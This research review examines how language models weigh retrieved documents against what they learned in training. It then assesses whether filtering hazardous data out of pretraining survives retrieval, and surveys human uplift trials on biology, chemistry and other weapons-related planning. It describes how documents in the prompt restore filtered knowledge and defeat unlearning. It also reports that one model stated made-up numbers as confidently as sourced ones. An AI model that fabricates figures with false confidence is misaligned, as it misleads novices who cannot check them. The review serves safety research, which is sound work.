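Even an irrelevant document can displace a stored answer. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT irrelevant passages with questions for which it had a firm answer. With one such passage, it gave that answer only 9.8% of the time, chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, and gave an irrelevant answer 18.2% of the time. Llama2-7B gave irrelevant answers 92.4% of the time. The researchers wanted models to abstain when the evidence was useless, so ChatGPT's behaviour was partly what they had hoped for, but a user would still have lost the stored answer when it was correct.

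*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) examined 200 cases in which Llama 3.1-70B answered correctly on its own but failed when given related text. In 93.5% of them, the model relied only on the text and responded that it was not enough to answer the question, even though the prompt included an instruction to use its own knowledge as well. According to Jeripity Venkata, the same study found that added text made models disregard known answers in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the text was relevant.

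The effect of unrelated text varies by model. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered the share by up to 28 percentage points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 in some Ministral models, making them more likely to give the answer they had learned in training.

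A wrong open-book answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. A net gain from search can also hide losses on individual questions, as it did for GPT-3 on PopQA. On DeR2, distractors turned the gain into a loss for most models.

### What deference gains and costs

A page can supply the host city of a future conference only if the model accepts the information on the page. The experiments with false documents show that models usually do. But this means a model can also accept a false answer from the prompt in place of a correct one it learned in training.

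Longpre and colleagues showed this trade-off in training. They added passages with swapped names to the training data and trained the model to give the answer in the passage. The memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model also got better at using ordinary passages to answer new questions whose answers had not appeared in training, with accuracy rising from 32.9% to 40.0%. But its accuracy with ordinary passages fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, which it could partly answer from memory.

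The *ClashEval* figures allow an estimate of when deference pays. Consider only questions where either the document or the model's own answer is right, but not both, and let d be the share where the document is right. Without documents, the model would get a share 1 − d right. With them, GPT-4o gets

0.903d + 0.327(1 − d),

because it adopted 90.3% of the correct documents and kept 32.7% of its own correct answers. The second amount is larger than the first when d is above 0.43. For Claude Opus, which kept 58.5% of its correct answers, the threshold is 0.32. Documents therefore helped GPT-4o on these conflicts only if they were right at least 43% of the time. A reliable reference work would easily meet that standard, but a set of pages that someone had deliberately filled with errors would not. The exact thresholds depend on how obvious the errors are.

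Adding more contradicting documents can make a model more likely to abandon its stored answer. When Lou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B one contradicting passage, it kept its stored answer 33.7% of the time, compared with 17.1% when they gave it eight. Agreement among independent sources is a good reason to change an answer, but copies of the same false claim could have a similar effect on the model.

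Instructions can reduce the danger. With Prompt E in Jeripity Venkata's study, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini kept most of their learned answers when documents contradicted them. But a model that follows such an instruction may also reject a true report of something that happened after its training, which the study did not test. A model told to trust documents may accept a false one.

Ideally, models would defer to documents more on facts that change than on facts that don't. Augenstein reports that her group's tests showed the reverse. False text most easily changed models' answers about facts that never change, while answers about facts that change regularly were harder to update. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry as a proxy for how often facts change. But most edits to an entry have nothing to do with the fact in question, and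 PopQA contains mostly stable facts.

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the contradictions themselves. Augenstein's group found that real search results seldom contradict what a model has learned, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models resist documents. So in ordinary use, deferring to documents probably helps more often than it harms. The harm occurs mostly when a page is wrong but believable, and Luo and colleagues found that models were least likely to warn the user in those cases.

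## Models trained without hazardous knowledge and then given documents

A model will often take an answer from a document even when it has learned a different one. Some developers now try to keep models from learning anything about certain hazardous subjects by removing text about them from the training data, a practice called data filtering. If documents can supply the missing knowledge, a filtered model with a search tool may still answer the questions its developer wanted it to fail.

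### Why developers filter training data

Most safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in a model's weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to screen requests and responses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that a determined attacker may still get past these safeguards and reach the knowledge. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Their developers can't monitor how people use them or recall the copies.

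Another option is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. It tends to suppress the knowledge without erasing it, so people can often restore it with a little more training. Filtering acts before the model has learned anything about the subject.

Several developers report training models without hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes removing harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared training-data filters among its priorities for biological and chemical security. But companies had published few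 details of their filters by 2025, so the best evidence on what filtering does comes from a public experiment.

### Filtering 400 million documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, but for some of them the text was filtered. The three-step filter targeted advanced biology topics that experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

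1. A language model reads 15,231 papers on the target topics and lists their specialist terms. The researchers keep a term only if it is much more typical of these papers than of biology in general, which leaves 6,178 terms.
2. A program looks for these terms in every training document. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contain fewer than two of them and pass without further checks.
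3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the rest in chunks from 0 to 1. The program removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This very low threshold reflects the researchers' decision to remove too much rather than too little.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms. The "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, which are ordinary web text, but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion, which include many scientific papers. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

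Both filters remove a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents on the target topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics. Even with the classifier, the program removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned a Covid variant, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

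### What the filtered models did not know

The standard test of this knowledge is multiple choice, with four options per question, and a model can score well on it without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone.

The researchers also used a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, which never shows the model the options side by side. They calculated how likely the model was to write each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and checked whether the correct one scored highest. Guessing gives 25% on both tests. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. All scores are percentages.

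| Training text | Fill-in | Multiple choice | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3 | 43.0 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 24.4 | 35.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 26.8 | 34.0 | 57.9 |

On the fill-in questions, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general scores hardly fell, although filtering removed more than 8% of the training documents. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

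On multiple choice, the filtered models stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing. They may have recognised some answers they could not have produced, or used clues in the wording that the researchers had not removed. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the drop, because when the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, both improved by about 2 points and the gap remained.

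Anthropic's results look weaker at first. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. They measure the effect as

share removed = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25),

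which gives 2.9 / 8.7, or 33%. But their test was multiple choice. On the multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance*, the same formula gives 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. The two studies therefore agree fairly well, and the near-total loss appears only on the fill-in test.

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* also had little hazardous knowledge. It scored 36.3% on the fill-in questions, compared with 46.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text. Filtering could therefore lower the score by only about 11 points.

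### The same subject with a passage in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether a document could supply the missing knowledge. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on the target topics. They wanted questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the prompt. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the group that led the work, compares the open-book test to RAG with perfect retrieval, because the prompt contained nothing misleading or off topic.

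The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and use the information in it, so a search tool that finds the right page can restore much of the missing knowledge.

The documents clearly supplied knowledge here, as with the nanochat models. The filtered models had seen almost no text on the target topics, and their closed-book scores show that they had learned little about these topics.

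EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remained because models answer best when they can use information from both their weights and the prompt. The filtered models had also seen few of the specialist terms in the abstracts, which could have made the abstracts harder for them to read.

A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, did reduce the models' use of the abstracts. It trains a finished model so that text on the target subject disrupts its internal processing while other text does not. Models with this training tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer. However, none of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, withstood every combination of attacks.

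The open-book test measures reading more than reasoning. A model could sometimes succeed just by choosing the option whose wording best matched the abstract. Claude was told to write challenging questions that required deep understanding and background knowledge, which seems to conflict with the aim of making them trivial with the abstract. But these weak models scored only about 45% on a general exam, so their success suggests that most of the questions were easy once the answer was in the prompt.

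The result therefore does not show that a filtered model could carry out a long task from documents. On DeR2, where no document stated the answer, the relevant papers helped much stronger models only modestly. *Deep Ignorance* did not test whether a filtered model would gain more or less than those models did. It might gain less, because it also lacks the background that helps a reader judge which papers matter and notice when one is wrong, or it might gain more, because it has more to learn from them.

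### Why perfect removal would not be enough

A year before these experiments, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that the problem would remain even if a developer could remove a subject completely. They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model has learned three rules:

- Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A cat that is big and striped is a tiger.
- Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

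A developer who wants the model to know nothing about tigers removes the second rule. The model still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean, so if a user writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers as before. The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

More formally, let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and x a question about the removed subject. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a user can find a prompt for which

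M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x).

They call this "ununlearning". The problem applies equally to a model that never saw the subject in training, which is the best result any unlearning method could achieve. They conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs during use. They add that these filters have limits too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

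*UnUnlearning* makes an argument but reports no experiments. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supports its conclusion, but in a simpler case, because the abstracts contained the answers. In the tiger example, the prompt supplies only a short definition, and the model combines it with what it already knows about cats, size and stripes. If this also works with real technical subjects, a document could restore much of the removed knowledge while containing little of it. The effect would depend on how well the model reasons, so filtering may protect less as models improve.

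### Finer filters

Filters have become more precise since 2025. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. A harmless document may contain a short passage on the unwanted subject, and models can learn from such passages. The language model GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Removing every document with such a passage would discard a lot of useful text.

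Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous subjects. They filtered medical tokens from training in two ways. In one, the model reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering tokens made the largest model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with over 7,000 times less compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to using about 30 times less compute.

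The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. This partly answers the worry that larger models would infer what a filter had removed, although 1.8 billion parameters is very small by current standards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the same trend holds for models trained on biological sequences.

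Even with a more precise filter, a user can still put a medical textbook in the prompt. Replacing medical words with blanks in the training data might make a model worse at reading medical text, since many of the words would be new to it. An open-book test like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would show whether it does.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering training data seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it targets a broad domain of knowledge than a narrow behaviour. Deciding what to remove is hard because whether a text is harmful depends on context.

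Moonshot's model may show that cybersecurity knowledge is hard to separate from general programming skill. The company removed cybersecurity data from the training material but wanted the model to remain good at programming in general. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). It still did better than Moonshot's previous model. Finding a flaw in a program probably depends largely on knowing how programs work.

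### If a person could search for it anyway

O'Brien and colleagues gave a reason in 2025 not to worry too much about filtered models with search tools. If a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, they wrote in a footnote, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. The argument needs three premises, and they left the last one unstated:

1. The model gets the information from a search tool.
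2. A person with the same tool could find the same information.
3. A person who has found it can do as much with it as they could with the model's help.

The first premise is true by assumption, since the argument is only about searchable material. The paper does contain some evidence that good material is hard to gather. According to its section on retraining filtered models, the standard collection of papers and test questions on the target topics cost more than $200,000 to make and required experts. But that figure includes the cost of writing the questions. Retraining a model also takes thousands of documents, while answering a question may take only one.

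The second premise is weakest when information is scattered. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5's own queries found far more of the evidence than searching for the full question did. A patient person could also write good queries, but they would need time and knowledge of which names and terms to try. That knowledge is part of what a model contributes from its weights.

The third premise is false for technical texts. Someone who has never studied physics could find the forum thread that helped with the exam question about Sirius and still be unable to adapt its calculation. They might not even recognise the thread as relevant, because it describes a different star.

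Models can also fail at this kind of work, as most did on DeR2 once the documents included distractors. A model that can't tell useful papers from distractors also adds little, but for a different reason. So the footnote's argument is strongest for plainly stated facts that any reader would understand, and it gets weaker as models become better than their users at finding, selecting and applying documents.

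The argument also weakens the case for filtering. If people can easily find a fact without a model's help, removing it from the training data achieves little, because a model that had memorised it would also add little. Filtering matters most for knowledge that people would struggle to find or understand by themselves, which is also where a model with a search tool could help them most.

Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, has since withdrawn the argument. In an autumn post, O'Brien (2026) writes that he had based it too much on the chatbots of 2025. AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously, even though he knows how to code and, by the footnote's reasoning, should gain little from them.

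His example shows that AI can help with tasks people can already do without it. It is weaker evidence about biology, because an agent can write and run code by itself but can't do most laboratory work. Measuring how much AI helps in biology requires trials that compare people who have it with people who have only ordinary resources.

O'Brien still considers filtering useful, but he now calls it insufficient for open-weight models and worries that companies treat it as a complete solution. In his view, a robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about a filtered subject when a document describes it, and researchers do not yet know how to build one that lasts.

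### Databases for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues see the open-book result as an advantage for models that stay on a developer's own servers. Much of the knowledge that developers want to filter out is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications. A developer could train a model without this knowledge, keep the relevant documents in a restricted database, and let the model search it only when answering trusted users, such as vetted vaccine researchers.

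This would let one model serve both groups, and the developer could change who has access without retraining it. But the developer would have to decide whom to trust. It would also have to keep the public version from finding the same information on the web or in a file a user uploads, so it would still need filters on prompts and answers. The proposal does not work for open-weight models, because whoever runs one can connect it to any documents they have.

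The trusted researchers might also get a less capable assistant, because research often requires combining facts from several papers, not just looking up a fact stated in one.

A different design keeps the knowledge in the weights but makes it removable. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio added separate groups of neurons to a model, one for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on text about virology, for example, only the virology group learns from it. The developer can then delete that group from the public version and keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run allows 16 configurations (2⁴), while filtering the training data would need a separate run for each.

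In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. The tests measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they did real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. A model that has lost its virology group could presumably still learn from a virology paper in its prompt, as the filtered models did. Anthropic also notes that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, a difficulty that Shumailov and colleagues also described with tigers and zebras.

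## Novices with internet search compared with novices who have AI

O'Brien assumed in a footnote that a person with a search engine could do as much as the same person with a model that does the searching. Researchers can test this by setting two groups the same task and giving both groups internet access but only one group AI. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

The internet-only group shows how well people do with search alone. Suppose 30% of the people with AI solve a problem. If 25% of the internet-only group solve it, AI added 5 percentage points to what people could do with the web. If 5% solve it, AI added 25 points.

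The difference between the two groups does not show how the model helped. The model might have stated a fact from its weights, found a page the person would have missed, explained a page the person had already found, or caught a mistake.

RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI both published studies of this comparison in 2024, and neither found a clear effect. RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet and others with the internet and a language model. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to the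 model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023, and 15 teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Two more trials appeared in February 2026. Both used models from mid-2025, but one found a large benefit from AI and the other found almost none.

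### Biology questions on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and tasks from eight sets. The novices did all the work on a computer ("in silico") and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The internet-only group used ordinary web search, with Google's AI summaries turned off. The other group could also use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

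The odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The headline result uses this odds ratio to describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but the increase in accuracy was smaller. Novices with the internet alone got about 5% right, so their odds were 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%, close to the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, and novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

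On a test of practical virology problems, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, novices with AI 27.7%, and experts 22.2%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score, though this may be partly because they had more time.

The results for six of the eight sets come from only ten people, who had no scientific background and worked through the questions over two months. They alternated between using AI and not using it, so something they learned from a model on one question could have helped them on a later question they answered without AI. The other 47 people had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each worked in one randomly assigned condition, and most did a single long task. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, so the direction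 of the result is fairly secure, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### The model often did better alone

On most question sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used models. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with the same kind of models, a search engine and plenty of time scored 25.3%. The models working alone answered from a single prompt, and the paper mentions no search tool for those runs. If they had none, their answers came from their weights.

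About 83% of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking is normally sensible, but a novice who cannot judge the answers may replace a right one with a wrong one.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions like the exam's. But a few participants found the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early. Leaked answers could account for some of the difference.

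The one set on which AI did not help is more informative about search. For this set, a long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the method. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, which is not a significant difference. We would expect this result if models mainly help novices by supplying or finding the right information. However, the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help with the task.

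One of the AI tools, Gemini Deep Research, searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. Participants could use it once an hour. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of the models' stored knowledge, what Deep Research found and how well people used both.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could carry out laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants came to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

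Participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core series modeling how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off to keep them from blocking useful answers. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Four people in that group later reported occasionally using AI anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

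| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without AI and four with it. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish it, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

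Results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval ranges from a moderate decrease in the chance of success to a large increase.

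Most forecasters had expected AI to help more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records, before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% for the internet-only group and 40% for the AI group.

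### Skill that text does not convey

The most common explanation for the difference between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. A written answer can list the steps of a procedure, but a beginner still has to handle the equipment, keep samples uncontaminated and recognise when cells look unhealthy. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, write that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. If they are right, neither a retrieved page nor a model's stored knowledge will be enough.

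The laboratory trial gives some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something.

But the trial also contains evidence against a strong version of the explanation. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells using web pages, videos and repeated practice, although researchers had expected this to be hard for beginners because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Most participants failed the other two tasks in the core sequence. One of those, assembling DNA, depends heavily on analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials, and much of that work is done on a screen.

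In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on beginners' lack of experience as a safeguard. They say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Novices' success at growing cells is consistent with this, but very few completed the full sequence, and the study's researchers had provided the laboratory and all the materials.

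### Bad advice and poor use of good advice

The models were also often wrong. In the DNA task, they frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was common, so missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

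This makes the two trials easier to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from 5% to 17%, a large relative gain, but most of their answers were still wrong. Those answers were to separate questions, whereas in a laboratory procedure one wrong choice can ruin everything that follows.

Small gains on each step can also be hard to see in the final result. If three independent tasks each have a 37% success rate, about 5% of people will complete all three (0.37³). If AI raises each rate to 45%, about 9% will (0.45³). In a group of 77, that means about seven people instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance in a trial of this size.

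The same models might have had a larger effect if participants had used them better. Some participants hardly used AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. More use alone therefore does not seem to be enough, perhaps because novices don't know which questions to ask or which answers to doubt.

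Such trials measure both what a model can do and how well people can use it, according to a post that one of the trial's senior authors wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A benchmark mainly measures what the model can do. Before the laboratory trial began, o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Four new leading models came out during the trial, so its results were already partly out of date when it ended.

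### Trials and risk reports from 2026

Later studies mostly measure written plans, which are quicker and safer to test than laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these studies at Amazon, with 527 people who had little or no training in the relevant field. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, using either an unreleased model or ordinary web search. Some planned first with web search and then revised their plans with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which involved AI.

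The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale. It also had to appear both in plans people wrote with the model from the start and in plans they revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer met the standard when the researchers retested it.

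Gupta and colleagues also had experts judge whether the instructions in the AI-assisted plans were as good as an expert's. In chemistry 69% were, but in biology only 19% were, and the study found no material uplift in either field. The chemistry result shows that expert-level output is not enough to show uplift, because people with web search may produce plans that are nearly as good. The biology result seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, but the studies used different models and tasks, and Amazon's standard was strict.

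Results from the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to those of Zhang and colleagues. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a complex virology procedure as those with only the internet. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that laboratory tests have confirmed that AI-written protocols are feasible. Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. That finding alone doesn't show that AI helped them, since many of the internet-only novices in the 2025 trial also succeeded at growing cells.

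Anthropic's risk reports include trials with more experienced people. In one, reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people who had used an earlier model. They also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Every participant's protocol had at least one critical failure. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 when it ran as an agent without a biologist, so the person again seems to have added little.

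In June, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, helped non-experts do significantly better in chemistry than a group with only internet access. In a separate biological exercise, every team's plan still had critical gaps. Testers noticed that the model presented numbers with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. Telling these apart required recalculating the numbers, which a novice often cannot do.

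It is less clear who benefits most. Anthropic's chemistry testers with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. But in an exercise on protecting crops, where every team had the model and someone skilled at using it, two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. Six teams are too few to settle the question, and the exercise had no group without AI.

Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons, according to MCNAIR's September 2026 review of one of the company's risk assessments. The reviewers encourage Anthropic to run larger human trials.

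No repeat of the eight-week laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, whose median prediction after learning the 2025 results was that 7% of an AI group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly models improve on benchmarks, and these predictions were made before there was evidence that 2026 models give more accurate laboratory advice.

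### The missing group

None of these trials reports results for people whose AI could not search. The models in Anthropic's trials had search and research tools, and participants with AI in the laboratory trial could also look things up themselves. So the uplift could come largely from stored knowledge, from better searching, or from explanations of pages that the internet-only group also found.

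Tests of models without human users offer a rough comparison. Edison Scientific reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.564 with tools on a suite of biology tests and about 0.40 without them, roughly 70% of the higher score. The run with tools also used a high reasoning setting, so search may account for only part of the gap.

A trial could measure this more directly by giving three groups internet access, one with no model, one with a model that cannot search, and one with a model that can. Comparing the first two groups would show what the model adds without searching, and comparing the last two would show what its own searches add. To find out how much a model's stored knowledge contributes, researchers could also add a group whose model can search but was trained on filtered data, like the models in *Deep Ignorance*.
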